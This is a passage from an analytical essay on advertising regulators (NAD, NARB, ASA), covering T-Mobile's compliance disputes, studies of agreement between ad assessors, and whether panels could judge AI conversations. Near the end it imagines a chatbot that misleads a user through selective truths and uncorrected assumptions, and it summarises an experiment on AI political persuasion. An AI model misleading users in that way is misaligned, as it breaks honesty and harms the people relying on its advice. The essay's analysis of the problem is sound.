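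A panel might not have to take the company's word for this. Someone with a Copilot licence could give it 100 ordinary office documents, ask for summaries and have people check them without knowing which tool wrote them. That would cost far more than reading a file of evidence, and an update might make the results obsolete within months. A more practical option would be to require the advertiser to state how many attempts it made, how it chose them and which version it tested.

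We may not learn much more from NAD's next cases. In May 2026 it announced that it had ended an inquiry into Kami Vision's claims that its camera uses AI to detect falls with very high accuracy. The company agreed to drop the claims permanently, according to BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims*. NAD therefore made no finding about how many falls the camera detects, which is what someone with a frail parent would most want to know.

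The British rules put the same burden on the advertiser. In *AI as a marketing term*, the ASA warns companies that they can't blame an outside developer if their AI product fails, or use not knowing how to test it as an excuse. But many ads make claims so general that there is very little to test. For *‘AI’ as a Marketing Term* (2024), the ASA used its monitoring software over three months in 2024 to collect about 16,000 different UK ads that mentioned AI. Among ads for established consumer products, such as phones and televisions, about 70% of the AI claims were general ones like "AI phone", and only 30% described a particular function or improvement. The general claims tell buyers almost nothing, but they are easier to support, because a manufacturer can do so by showing that the product contains some AI, as Horizon Brands did with its chip.

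### The ad and the tool's own answers

The ASA's ruling on PixVideo, an AI video-making app, shows how far an ad can differ from what the product does. In a YouTube ad, a red scribble covered a young woman's midriff in the "before" picture. In the "after" picture, which appeared above the words "Erase anything", the scribble and some of her clothing were gone. Eight people complained that the ad sexualised women. Saeta Tech, the company's name according to Scottish Legal News' *UK watchdog bans AI advert which ‘objectified and sexualised’ women*, said the app couldn't remove clothing and blocked explicit images, but admitted that the ad risked implying otherwise.

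Lewis Silkin's *ASA upholds complaints about ad for AI tool* (2026) describes how the ASA accepted the company's account of the app but still upheld the complaints. The ASA objected to what the ad implied viewers could do to a woman's picture without her consent, whether or not the app allowed it. The complaints were about harm and offence, so the ASA did not rule on whether the ad misled people about what the app did, although it probably was misleading if the company's account was accurate.

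In August 2026 the ASA published *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, guidance that applies familiar rules to ads for AI assistants. A vague promise of productivity may count as puffery, which suggests that Microsoft would have been safer with a slogan than with percentages. An advertiser whose app estimates the nutrients in a meal from a photo needs evidence that the estimates are accurate. If the app scans the photo for free but charges for advice, the ad must say so. The ASA also advises against implying that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist, and strongly discourages presenting such a service as suitable for a crisis.

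The same guidance states that the CAP Code applies to ads and not to the products in them, so the ASA cannot comment on what an AI product does or fails to do. In August 2026, the ASA upheld a complaint about an ad for Candy AI, an app for creating an AI companion, under its rules on responsibility, offence and harmful gender stereotypes. The company promised to change the phrase "control her". The ruling did not cover what the companions say to users.

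NAD's remit is also limited to advertising, though it defines advertising broadly. It reviewed Microsoft's support pages because they were part of a website that sold Copilot licences. But a summary that Copilot writes for an employee is not normally an ad, even if it is wrong. Such output matters to NAD mainly when a company shows it in an ad or offers it as evidence. Ads placed inside chatbot answers are a separate matter. NAD's remedies are also limited to advertising, so Microsoft could follow its recommendations by rewording the website without changing Copilot.

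If a company advertised a diet assistant only as a source of recipe ideas, the ASA could check whether it supplied recipes. But if the assistant then told a user that a 900-calorie dinner contained 400 calories, neither the ASA nor the NAD would have an advertising claim to judge.

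## T-Mobile's repeated cases and the limits of voluntary compliance

Apple and Microsoft disagreed with parts of NAD's decisions but said they would follow them. T-Mobile usually says the same when it loses, but its rivals have repeatedly complained that the next version of the ad was no better. Of the 24 compliance cases NAD closed in 2025, four concerned T-Mobile. NAD can't fine anyone or order an ad off the air, so T-Mobile's record is a good test of NAD's influence over a company that keeps taking part but may not be complying.

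### Seven challenges and four compliance cases

BBB National Programs' list of NAD cases for 2025 includes seven challenges to T-Mobile's ads, all brought by AT&T or Verizon, its two main rivals. The table dates each case by the month of its published report.

| Month | Challenger | Subject | Result | Compliance cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | AT&T | "Families can save 20% every month" | T-Mobile should change or drop the claim | 1 |
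| January | AT&T | "Save on every plan vs. the other big guys" | T-Mobile should change or drop the claim | 2 |
| March | Verizon | Satellite service using Starlink | Evidence supported every claim | 0 |
| May | Verizon | Savings of 20% | T-Mobile should change or drop the claims | 1 |
| May | AT&T | Prices of wireless plans | Closed without a decision on the claims | 0 |
| December | AT&T | Price increases, satellite coverage, added value | Evidence supported some claims | 0 |
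| December | AT&T | 5G network capacity | Referred to government agencies | 0 |

T-Mobile won the first satellite case outright and part of AT&T's December case. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain T-Mobile Claims Supported, Recommends Modifications to Others* (2026) explains that T-Mobile could support its claim that it had raised the price of its talk, text and data plans only once in ten years, but not its claim that AT&T and Verizon had together announced ten price increases in two years. T-Mobile had also won its appeal over whether Charter was one of the "big guys".

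T-Mobile also challenges its competitors' advertising at NAD. NAD closed four of these challenges in 2025, and T-Mobile won at least part of three.

### From "save 20%" to "save up to 20%"

T-Mobile includes some streaming services in its plans at little or no extra cost, while its rivals charge for them. Suppose a T-Mobile plan costs $100 a month with streaming, and a Verizon plan costs $100 without it or $125 with it. Switching to T-Mobile saves 20% for a family that wants streaming and nothing for a family that doesn't. The dispute was about which comparison people would expect from an ad that promised savings of 20%.

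NAD had objected to T-Mobile's claims about 20% savings as early as November 2022, and again in November 2024. On 16 January 2025 it ruled against another such claim, in a case AT&T had brought through SWIFT, NAD's fast-track process. The claim appeared in a commercial called "Holidays Are Coming in Hot", according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue “Families Can Save 20% Every Month”* (2025). Even with the fast-track process, the decision came after the holidays.

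Verizon challenged the same commercial, along with a brochure, a press release and T-Mobile's online savings calculator. During the case, T-Mobile rewrote the claim to say that families would save 20% compared with the other companies' plans "plus streaming services". NAD decided on 19 May that people would still expect to save on the phone plan alone. It also objected that the ads didn't make clear that the offer required three lines, as BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue Certain Comparative Savings Claims* (2025) explains.

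T-Mobile appealed, and in August NARB agreed with NAD that the words "plus streaming" did not properly explain the comparison. T-Mobile said it disagreed but would comply.

Verizon soon complained that the revised ads gave the same impression. NARB opened a compliance case and in October recommended further changes, which T-Mobile accepted. In the next version, T-Mobile told customers they could "save up to 20%" and added, "By getting built-in benefits they leave out." Verizon called the changes "superficial, cosmetic tweaks" and asked for another review, which NARB opened in December. T-Mobile replied that it had acted in good faith and had already stopped running several of the ads. It also argued that its new claims were "materially different", so NARB should not review them as a compliance matter.

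NARB disagreed. On 22 January 2026, just over a year after NAD's decision about the holiday commercial, it concluded that T-Mobile had not made a "bona fide attempt" to comply, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026).

T-Mobile had a point about the wording, since "up to 20%" is a weaker claim than "20%" and the new line did mention benefits. But people couldn't tell from the line that T-Mobile had added the price of optional services to its rivals' bills, and they could easily have thought the benefits came on top of a 20% saving.

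### What NAD can do after a decision

NAD's mildest sanction is publicity. It announces its decisions in press releases, which normally include the advertiser's promise to comply. If someone doubts that promise, NAD or NARB can open a compliance case and ask the advertiser to explain what it has changed. The advertiser has ten business days to answer, or five after a SWIFT case. BBB National Programs' rules set out what NAD does next:

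- If the ad now complies, NAD closes the case.
- If the advertiser has made a reasonable attempt but the ad still concerns NAD, it recommends further changes.
- If the advertiser has had enough time and has made no genuine attempt, NAD refers the case to a government agency and tells the press.

If an advertiser accepts further changes but doesn't make them promptly, NAD may also recommend, but cannot require, that the advertiser correct the false impression its ads have left.

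Giving an advertiser another chance makes sense if it misunderstood the decision. But a company that wanted to delay could change a few words after each objection. Suppose NAD objected to "Boils in 45 seconds" and the kettle maker switched to "Boils in as little as 45 seconds", then to "45-second boiling". NAD would have to interpret each new version, and the maker could keep advertising in the meantime.

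A petition to reopen the original case suspends the compliance case until NAD rules on the petition. If NAD agrees to reopen the original case, the compliance case ends. In January 2026, NARB initially decided to refer T-Mobile to the FTC. T-Mobile then said it planned to petition NAD with new evidence for its savings claims, and this apparently put the referral on hold. The threat evidently mattered to T-Mobile, but the rules also let it postpone a referral.

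### What happens to referrals

NAD referred 12 of the 143 cases it closed in 2025 to government agencies. Four were compliance cases. In the other eight, NAD had not ruled on the claims, and most of the advertisers had probably refused to take part or failed to reply.

BBB National Programs doesn't report what the agencies did about any of the 12. Neither the FTC nor NAD appears to have announced an outcome for T-Mobile's December 2025 referral. Without a record of outcomes, an advertiser can't tell how seriously to take the threat of referral. Most companies would presumably do a good deal to avoid a referral if the FTC acted on half of them, but some might consider the risk worth taking if it acted on one in fifty.

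Government action can cost a company more than an NAD decision. In October 2026 New York's attorney general announced a settlement with T-Mobile over 2024 price increases that affected customers it had earlier promised stable prices. *Some T-Mobile customers may finally get something back* (Oberoi, 2026) puts the benefits to customers in the state at more than $38 million, including refunds and free phones. Those who stay with T-Mobile will also have their prices frozen until at least 2029. There is no sign that an NAD referral led to this settlement.

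It also shows that NAD answers a narrow question. NAD had accepted T-Mobile's claim that it had raised prices only once in ten years, and that claim can be true even if the increase broke a promise.

### The 95% compliance rate

The claim that advertisers comply with about 95% of NAD's decisions is common but hard to trace to a published calculation. BBB National Programs' report for 2025 gives no compliance rate.

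The 2025 figures suggest one way to arrive at it. NAD found fault with at least one claim in 86 cases, and four compliance cases ended in a referral. Counting every decision that didn't lead to a referral as obeyed gives a rate of 82 out of 86, or 95%. The match may be a coincidence, and some of the four referrals concerned decisions from earlier years.

A rate calculated this way would overstate compliance. It would count T-Mobile as complying throughout 2025, even though NARB decided three weeks into 2026 that the company had made no genuine attempt to comply. It would also leave out the eight advertisers that NAD referred without ruling on their claims. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 82 out of 94, or 87%.

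Both calculations assume that an advertiser has complied unless NAD finds otherwise. Rivals like Verizon watch closely for noncompliance, but an advertiser whose challenger has lost interest may get much less attention. NAD could produce a better compliance figure by taking a random sample of decisions and checking the companies' ads six months later. It would need to report separately how many companies had dropped the claim, corrected it or only reworded it.

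### Verizon goes to court

T-Mobile had meanwhile begun telling customers of the other big carriers, in a new campaign, that they could save over $1,000 a year by switching. Verizon sued in a Manhattan federal court on 4 February 2026 instead of taking this campaign to NAD. It argued that the claims were "substantially identical" to those NARB had found misleading, according to Claims Journal (2026).

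Judge Lewis Kaplan granted a preliminary injunction on 30 March, less than eight weeks later. *Court enjoins T-Mobile's "Save over $1000" campaign for comparing apples to oranges* (2026) summarises his reasoning. T-Mobile's calculator put the T-Mobile plan at $143 a month and Verizon's at $260, a difference of $1,404 a year. But it compared T-Mobile's promotional price with Verizon's standard one. It also added the full cost of Verizon's streaming bundles without allowing for the extra services in them, and included the cost of a satellite service that most Verizon customers don't buy. With these errors corrected, the saving fell to $228.84 a year.

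T-Mobile said its ads accurately showed what Verizon customers would have to pay for the same benefits. It also accused Verizon of hypocrisy, with some justification. Until at least the start of T-Mobile's campaign, Verizon's website had its own calculator, which added the price of Verizon's optional extras to its rivals' plans. T-Mobile filed a counterclaim over Verizon's savings ads but didn't ask for an injunction. In September 2026, T-Mobile and Verizon agreed to drop an advertising case in New York, apparently this one (Neenan, 2026, *T-Mobile Countersuing AT&T for False Ads*).

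The injunction came quickly, while eight months passed between NAD's decision for Verizon and NARB's finding that T-Mobile hadn't complied. T-Mobile also had to obey the injunction. But a lawsuit of this kind costs far more than an NAD challenge, and few of the companies that use NAD could afford to rely on the courts.

### AT&T puts the record in a commercial

On 23 October 2025 AT&T launched a commercial in which the actor Luke Wilson held a mock newspaper with the headline "T-Mobile Most Challenged for Deceptive Ads". In the small print, AT&T said the headline was based on challenges by competitors from 2022 to 2025. The commercial didn't name NAD, but AT&T said in its press release that the "Better Business Bureau's advertising watchdog" had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years.

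NAD demanded the next day that AT&T withdraw both. It relied on section 2.1(I)(2) of its rules, under which companies that take part in a case agree:

- not to issue a press release about a decision;
- not to mischaracterise a decision, or use it or NAD's announcement of it in advertising or promotion;
- not to pass a decision to outsiders without NAD's permission.

BBB National Programs (2025) argued that a voluntary system depends on the parties following both the letter and the spirit of these rules. The ban makes practical sense because companies would be less willing to defend their ads at NAD if a rival could use every loss in a commercial, and some might file challenges mainly to collect material for their own ads.

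Several television networks then stopped running the commercial, according to AT&T's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), which it filed against BBB National Programs in a Texas federal court on 30 October. AT&T argued that the ban applied only to the parties in a particular case, and that it had not been a party to several of the 16. It also argued that the commercial mentioned challenges but no decisions, that the press release was about an advertising campaign, and that AT&T had never signed a contract to follow NAD's rules. It said a court order against truthful statements about information NAD itself had published would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

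AT&T's reading of the rule is fairly convincing for the commercial, but less so for the press release, which counted NAD's adverse findings and used the total to promote AT&T. The headline also deserves the scrutiny that NAD gives other ads, because many viewers would probably take "most challenged for deceptive ads" to mean that T-Mobile's ads were the most deceptive. But anyone willing to pay the fee can bring a challenge, and AT&T itself had brought several of those against T-Mobile.

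The lawsuit soon affected another case. AT&T had challenged T-Mobile's claim to have 40% more 5G capacity than its competitors. T-Mobile refused to take part, saying it could not safely share information with a company that denied being bound by NAD's rules. On 10 December NAD announced it would refer T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys general, and would also notify platforms that had carried the ads, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

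T-Mobile's concern was reasonable. The rules also require the parties to keep the evidence in a case confidential, and AT&T's argument that it had no contract with NAD would apply to that duty too. Even if NAD had withheld T-Mobile's trade secrets, AT&T would have received a detailed summary. This referral shouldn't count as evidence that T-Mobile ignored a decision, because NAD never made one.

On 18 December BBB National Programs withdrew its demand "in all respects", and AT&T dropped the lawsuit the next day. The Desk's *BBB National Programs retracts challenge of AT&T ad spot* (2025) reports that the organisation accepted that AT&T had based the commercial on public information, not on any specific NAD decision. A T-Mobile spokesperson explained the withdrawal differently, telling Broadband Breakfast that AT&T had threatened a small non-profit with "endless, expensive litigation" (*AT&T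 Drops Ad Watchdog Suit*, 2025).

No judge ruled on the ban, and BBB National Programs still says in its announcements that companies may not use them for promotion. But a company planning a similar commercial now has a helpful precedent, especially if it can afford to sue.

### Sixteen findings in four years

The 16 decisions listed in AT&T's complaint support two explanations of T-Mobile's record: rivals often challenge the company at NAD, and losing there doesn't always deter it.

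Two of T-Mobile's claims account for four of the 16 decisions. Verizon and Charter each challenged T-Mobile's promise of savings of up to 50% on home internet, and Comcast and Charter each challenged the line "Don't you worry 'bout speed". AT&T counted the decisions separately, although each claim came from a single campaign.

T-Mobile also doesn't lose an unusually large share of its cases. In 2025, NAD ruled on the substance of five challenges to T-Mobile's ads and found fault in four. AT&T lost at least part of both its cases as an advertiser, and Verizon lost at least part of two out of three. These numbers are very small, but they give no reason to think the T-Mobile ads NAD examined were worse than its rivals'. NAD examined more of T-Mobile's ads, and AT&T brought five of the seven challenges.

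T-Mobile's repeated claims are evidence of weak deterrence. Four of the 16 decisions, from November 2022 to May 2025, concerned claims of 20% savings. T-Mobile also faced four NAD compliance cases in 2025. AT&T and Verizon faced none, although NARB reviewed AT&T's compliance over an ad for satellite calling. Rivals' eagerness to file complaints may explain some of this difference, but not NARB's conclusion that T-Mobile had made no genuine attempt to comply.

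In its complaint, AT&T alleges that T-Mobile asks for extensions and delays changes to keep its ads on the air. T-Mobile does continue to use NAD, however, and sometimes accepts defeat promptly. In March 2026, for example, it lost an appeal over satellite coverage and agreed to comply. Even so, it has an incentive to delay. If each new customer were worth $100 a year in profit, about 340 of them would cover the $33,750 fee for an appeal, and NAD can't make a company give up what it earned from a misleading ad.

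A decision and some bad publicity may well be enough for most advertisers, but a company that returns to NAD with a fourth version of the same claim needs something stronger. The ASA can require a persistent offender to submit its posters for checking before they go up, and NAD could ask for a similar commitment before it closes a second compliance case about one claim. If T-Mobile refused, NAD would have a clear reason to refer the company without having to interpret another slogan first.

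## Do different assessors reach the same verdict?

Researchers could directly test whether different assessors would reach the same verdicts as the ASA or NAD by giving the same ads to two groups who don't know each other's verdicts, then counting how often the verdicts match. This measure is called inter-rater agreement. Uphold rates don't show it, and NARB hears too few appeals to show it either.

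Suppose two panels judge the same 100 ads. Each finds 50 misleading, and they reach the same verdict on 80.

| | Panel B: misleading | Panel B: not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A: misleading | 40 | 10 |
| Panel A: not misleading | 10 | 40 |

Agreement of 80% sounds high, but two panels that tossed a coin for every ad would agree on about 50. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

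kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means the panels always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Researchers generally regard 0.6 as reasonable agreement. Even so, 20 of the 100 advertisers would have got the opposite verdict from the other panel.

Raw agreement means even less when panels uphold nearly every complaint. Suppose each panel found 90 of the 100 ads misleading, in line with the ASA Council's 90% uphold rate, and they still agreed on 80. All 80 would be ads that both panels found misleading. Chance alone would produce 82 matches, so kappa would be slightly negative.

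### Rating beer ads against the industry's code

Public health researchers have tested this with alcohol ads. A team led by Thomas Babor of the University of Connecticut turned the rules in the advertising code of the Beer Institute, an American trade association, into statements, such as that an ad shows excessive drinking, and asked people how far they agreed with each. In 2008 the team reported that 74 people had rated five ads twice, a week apart. Their answers to most of the statements were fairly stable, and raters without training were also consistent with one another.

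Babor, Xuan and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the US Beer Institute’s Self-Regulation Code*, applied the method to all 289 beer ads shown nationally during ten years of college basketball tournaments. Members of the research team first set aside 41 ads they thought clearly complied with the rules. Fifteen public health professionals then rated the other 248, answering 39 questions about each. About a month later they rated the same ads again, with their own earlier answers and the group's averages in front of them. This procedure, the Delphi technique, helps a group reach a consensus.

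It also makes the final ratings a poor measure of independent agreement, because some raters will have moved towards the average. ASA Council members face a similar influence when they read a staff recommendation before voting.

The professionals found that between 35% and 74% of the ads broke the code. Both figures came from the same people judging the same ads. The difference depended on which version of the code the researchers applied, whether they left out technical rules, and how they combined 15 opinions into one verdict. By contrast, the Beer Institute's own review board had never found an ad in breach, according to David Jernigan, a public health researcher quoted in Medical Xpress' *Beer-industry advertising guidelines* (2013).

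The table gives the percentage of ads in breach of the 1997 code under three ways of counting.

| Rule | Most raters saw some breach of the rule | Most raters saw the same breach | The average answer clearly indicated a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No excessive, irresponsible or illegal drinking | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| No content meant to appeal mainly to people under the legal age | 17% | 14% | 12% |
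| No exaggerated claims about the product | 47% | 34% | 16% |
| Any rule in the code | 74% | 70% | 48% |

Suppose eight of the 15 raters think an ad exaggerates, but some object to one part of it and some to another. The ad is in breach only under the first method. If the same eight agree with one particular statement and the other seven disagree with it, the ad is in breach under the second method too. But the average answer then falls near the middle of the scale, so the ad passes under the third method. Two panels with identical opinions could therefore publish different verdicts if they used different voting rules.

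The table's rule on exaggerated claims is the closest to a rule against misleading ads, and the counting method affects its results most. Raters mostly applied it to ads suggesting that people need beer for social or other kinds of success, which few ads would state outright. Babor and colleagues attribute the pattern to ambiguity. Raters can judge from a scene whether people are drinking too much, but they have to infer what the ad implies about success.

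### What a larger panel can fix

In a separate experiment, Babor, Xuan and Damon asked 286 people to rate six alcohol ads and concluded that a panel needs at least 15 raters to give reliable results (*A New Method for Evaluating Compliance with Industry Self‐Regulation Codes*, 2013). To see why larger panels help, suppose that 70% of all potential assessors would find the kettle poster misleading and that panel members vote independently.

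| Size of each panel | Chance that two panels agree about the poster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 15 | 90% |

The ASA Council has 12 members plus a chair, which is fairly close to 15, but a standard NARB panel has only five. Adding members would not help with the closest cases. If potential assessors split evenly over the poster, two panels of 101 members each would still agree only half the time.

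Published reliability figures often describe a whole panel's average rating, which is much steadier than one person's. Noel, Babor and Robaina (2018), in *Reliability and validity of the Alcohol Marketing Assessment Rating Tool (AMART)*, report reliability scores of 0.85 to 0.99 for nine questions about alcohol ads, where 1 is perfect. These scores are for the average ratings of panels of eight to 14 experts, who had also seen one another's ratings before giving their final answers. The 14-person panel scored 0.91 on whether an ad used content associated with people under the legal drinking age or meant to appeal mainly to them. That corresponds to only about 0.42 for a single expert.

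The same paper gives kappas of 0.71 to 0.94 for agreement between the nine-question test and a longer version of it, using the same people's answers. These kappas don't measure agreement between raters.

### Who the assessors are

The 286 raters included health professionals and a community group representing people the code was meant to protect, such as those under 21. The researchers chose the six ads because they seemed likely to break the code. The professionals found significantly fewer breaches than the community group. Medical Xpress reports one explanation from Babor and Jernigan, that older experts are worse at noticing humour and sexual suggestion aimed at the young. But the community group may have been too quick to see breaches, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which group was right.

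A study in Brazil found a different pattern when 31 health professionals and 110 high-school students rated five popular beer ads against the national code. Their ratings were similar overall, but the professionals found more breaches of the section on excessive drinking.

Two British studies asked people to judge television ads for alcohol against the broadcast code that the ASA administers. Searle, Alston and French (2014), in *Do UK Television Alcohol Advertisements Abide by the Code of Broadcast Advertising*, showed each of 373 adults one of seven recent ads, and 75% thought the ad they saw broke at least one rule. Lloyd, Cameron and colleagues (2020), in *Do marketing and alcohol treatment/public health experts think televised alcohol advertisements abide*, showed all seven ads to 25 marketing experts and 25 experts in public health or alcohol treatment. The 50 experts saw a breach in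 83% of their assessments.

The experts and the public ranked the ads in much the same order, from most to least often in breach, with a correlation of 0.88. But the health experts found more breaches in all seven ads than the marketing experts did, and more than the public did. A regulator has to decide whether an ad breaks a rule, and groups that rank ads similarly can still disagree about that, so the high correlation is only partly reassuring.

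The 75% and 83% are also less damning than they seem, because the experts' questionnaire had 36 items and agreeing with one could be enough to record a breach. Someone who wrongly agreed with each item just 5% of the time would find a breach in 84% of ads. Such mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because the experts' answers were not spread evenly across the rules. In more than half their assessments, they saw a breach of the rule against implying that alcohol makes people popular or confident.

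The ASA's staff had reached a very different result with other ads a few years earlier. For the *Alcoholic Drinks Advertisements Compliance Survey 2008*, they checked 456 alcohol ads from that December and found five in breach, including two of the 52 on television. Staff picked out ads that might break a rule and showed them to a panel of experienced colleagues, who recorded a breach only if all of them agreed.

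Requiring unanimity probably made little difference here, because the panel failed to agree on only two ads. Staff evidently didn't think most of the others came close to breaking a rule. They may have known from past rulings how the ASA interpreted its rules, while the outside raters took the wording at face value. Or years of looking at alcohol ads may have made staff too tolerant. Giving staff and outsiders the same ads, with the same explanation of the rules, would help separate these possibilities.

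### Complaints judged a second time

Two Australian studies gave outsiders cases that a panel had already decided. The earlier one, Jones and Donovan's *Self-regulation of alcohol advertising* (2002), used nine alcohol ads that had drawn complaints to the country's Advertising Standards Board, which had found no breaches. Eight marketing academics judged the ads without knowing the board's decisions, and most of them saw a breach in seven of the nine. Most of a group of advertising students saw a breach in all nine.

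Six years later, Jones, Hall and Munro repeated the exercise with 14 complaints under a revised alcohol code (*How effective is the revised regulatory code for alcohol advertising in Australia?*, 2008). Most of the independent experts saw a breach in eight cases, and there was no majority either way in the other six. The board had upheld none of the complaints, and a separate panel for the alcohol code had upheld one.

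Jones and Donovan suggest that the board's members may have lacked objectivity or expertise. The gap is too wide for a few close cases to explain. But the outsiders might have set a lower threshold than the board, and in the later study they read the complaints as well as the ads, which could have drawn their attention to possible faults. Kappa is uninformative in the earlier comparison because it is zero whenever one side gives the same verdict every time and the other doesn't.

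### The Australian panel and public opinion

The organisation behind the board, now called Ad Standards, has also tested the board's decisions against public opinion for complaints about discrimination, sex, violence, language, and health and safety. The Advertising Standards Bureau's *Community Perceptions 2007-2017* (2017) combines results for 86 ads from several surveys and compares each board decision with whether more people found the ad acceptable or unacceptable.

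| Result | Ads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Board and public agreed | 44 | 51% |
| Public had no clear majority view | 23 | 27% |
| Public was stricter than the board | 11 | 13% |
| Board was stricter than the public | 8 | 9% |

The bureau's chief executive emphasised that the board's decisions had agreed with majority opinion, or at least not contradicted it, 78% of the time. That figure counts the borderline ads as agreements, even though there was no majority opinion on them to contradict. Among the 63 ads on which the public had a clear view, the board agreed with it on 44, or 70%. Chance would produce about 53% agreement, given how often each side found ads unacceptable, so kappa is only about 0.36. All the ads had drawn complaints, though, so agreement would probably be higher across ordinary advertising.

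Whether the public or the board was stricter depended on the subject. On sex and nudity, the public was stricter about seven ads and more lenient about one. On discrimination, the board was stricter about all three ads on which they disagreed, and six of the ten ads were borderline. These differences would be more useful to the people making the decisions than a single figure for overall agreement, which hides them.

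Ad Standards' *Community Perceptions Research* (2021) gives more detail on 12 newer ads. The researchers surveyed 1,500 people online, and about 1,000 rated each ad before and after reading the relevant rule. After reading the rule, a clear majority agreed with the panel on six ads, and opinion was divided on three. The panel had cleared the other three, but between 59% and 74% of people rejected them. This split is very close to the earlier one, although this time the public was stricter than the panel in every disagreement.

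Reading the rule sometimes changed people's minds a good deal. The share who found a pizza restaurant's commercial acceptable fell from 82% to 57% after they read the rule on discrimination. The panel had cleared the ad, so a majority agreed with it both times, but the second majority was much smaller. Reading the rule generally made less difference for ads about sexual appeal.

Age mattered as well. For example, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 accepted a lingerie shop's window display, but only 18% of those aged 55 or over did. A panel can agree with the majority and still disagree with most people in one age group. Panel members also disagree with each other, and Ad Standards says decisions "can often come down to a vote".

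### Why misleading claims are different

None of these studies reassessed ASA or NAD cases about misleading claims, and their results apply to such cases only in part. In cases about taste or offence, public opinion is close to being the standard. The ASA commissioned Ipsos' *Public perceptions of harm and offence in UK advertising* because some of its rules require judgments about prevailing standards in society. A person who says an ad is offensive therefore supplies some of the evidence the panel needs.

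Asking people whether the kettle poster is misleading would be much less useful, because most don't know how long a full kettle takes to boil and haven't seen the maker's test report. They can say what they take the poster to mean, but someone with the evidence has to decide whether that meaning is true.

The alcohol studies are a closer comparison, since many of the rules concern what an ad implies. They suggest that panels would agree more often about express claims than about implied ones. But advertisers must substantiate their claims, which probably makes verdicts on misleading ads more consistent than the interpretations behind them. If the kettle maker had no test results, it would lose at both panels, even if one took the ad to mean a full kettle and the other a single cup.

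A proper test would therefore have to record each panel's interpretation separately from its verdict. It should also include complaints that staff closed without investigation, because a sample of published rulings would consist almost entirely of upheld complaints and make kappa hard to interpret. The interpretation stage needn't be expensive. Babor's 15 professionals took about six minutes over each beer ad and were paid $9,000 in total for both rounds. At that speed, interpreting 100 ads would take each assessor about ten hours, but weighing the evidence in each case would take much longer.

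### Stability and accuracy

Agreement between assessors doesn't show that their judgments are stable over time, because two panels could agree today and both reach a different verdict next year. The 2008 study tested stability over only a week, so people may have remembered their earlier answers. In the beer study a month passed between ratings, but raters saw the group's averages before the second round, so any changes partly reflect the group's influence.

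Stable verdicts over several years matter more to advertisers. A panel could test its stability by mixing a few old cases, with the dates and company names removed, in with its new ones. A changed verdict wouldn't always be a mistake, because what people understand by a word such as "fibre" can change. The panel would need to know whether consumers' understanding had changed along with its own.

Checking whether verdicts are accurate also requires that kind of outside evidence. Suppose everyone on both panels normally fills the kettle to make tea for a family, so they all take "Boils in 45 seconds" to mean a full kettle, and they say the same a year later. If a well-designed survey then found that hardly anyone else read the poster that way, the panels would have been consistent but wrong.

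Disagreement between panels limits how accurate they can be on average. In the first example, the two panels disagreed on 20 of the 100 ads. If each ad has a correct verdict, one panel must be wrong on each of those 20, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 90%. Their agreement on the other 80 doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both panels could be wrong. The Australian academics and students mostly agreed with each other and disagreed with the board. This is good evidence that the board interpreted the alcohol rules unusually narrowly, but it doesn't show what the ads led drinkers to believe.

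## Could a panel judge persuasive conversations with AI?

The assessors in those studies judged ads that the public could also see. Conversations with AI systems are mostly private, and no two are quite alike. We can test how much of the advertising model would still work by imagining a panel whose only task is to read a conversation and rule on whether the AI system's side of it would mislead an average user.

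Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to recommend a kettle and mentions that she makes tea for five people before work. The chatbot suggests the kettle from the poster and says it boils in 45 seconds. She asks about a rival model, and it replies that opinions are mixed. She writes that she is delighted that she can make everyone's tea in under a minute, and the chatbot wishes her a good morning without correcting her. Every sentence it wrote may be true, because the kettle does boil one cup in 45 seconds and opinions are mixed about most kettles.

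This is harder to judge than the poster in most ways, but the panel doesn't have to guess how much water the reader had in mind or what she concluded, because she said both.

### What the advertising model would lose

Everyone who passes the poster sees the same words, so one ruling covers them all. A ruling on one chatbot conversation may not apply to the next. If the next user lives alone and drinks one cup at a time, "45 seconds" is a good answer for him. The panel would also have to rethink the idea of the average consumer. British law already allows for an average member of a particular group, but here the group would be people who had told the chatbot the same things, which might be only one person.

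A false impression can also build up over several messages. In the kettle conversation, that impression depends on what the woman said about her family, the chatbot's figure and its failure to correct her. Advertising panels are used to judging overall impressions, but usually those of a poster or short commercial, not of advice spread over weeks. Two assessors could agree that a long conversation misled someone and still blame different parts of it.

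NAD relies on competitors to find misleading claims, but the rival kettle maker will never see this conversation. It could ask the chatbot the same question, but it might get a different answer.

The duty of substantiation would be the hardest part to replace. A kettle maker can gather evidence for its poster in advance, but a chatbot composes its claims during the conversation, so its developer can't hold evidence for each one beforehand. A panel could instead ask for tests of how often the chatbot's statements about products are correct. But a high accuracy rate wouldn't show that a particular claim about a kettle was correct. Someone would have to check that claim afterwards, and the panel would have to do much of that work.

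### An experiment with 77,000 people

The largest study of how such conversations change minds is about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting a lot of facts. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

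Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. A panel that judged each message separately, as if it were an ad, could therefore underestimate the effect of the whole conversation.

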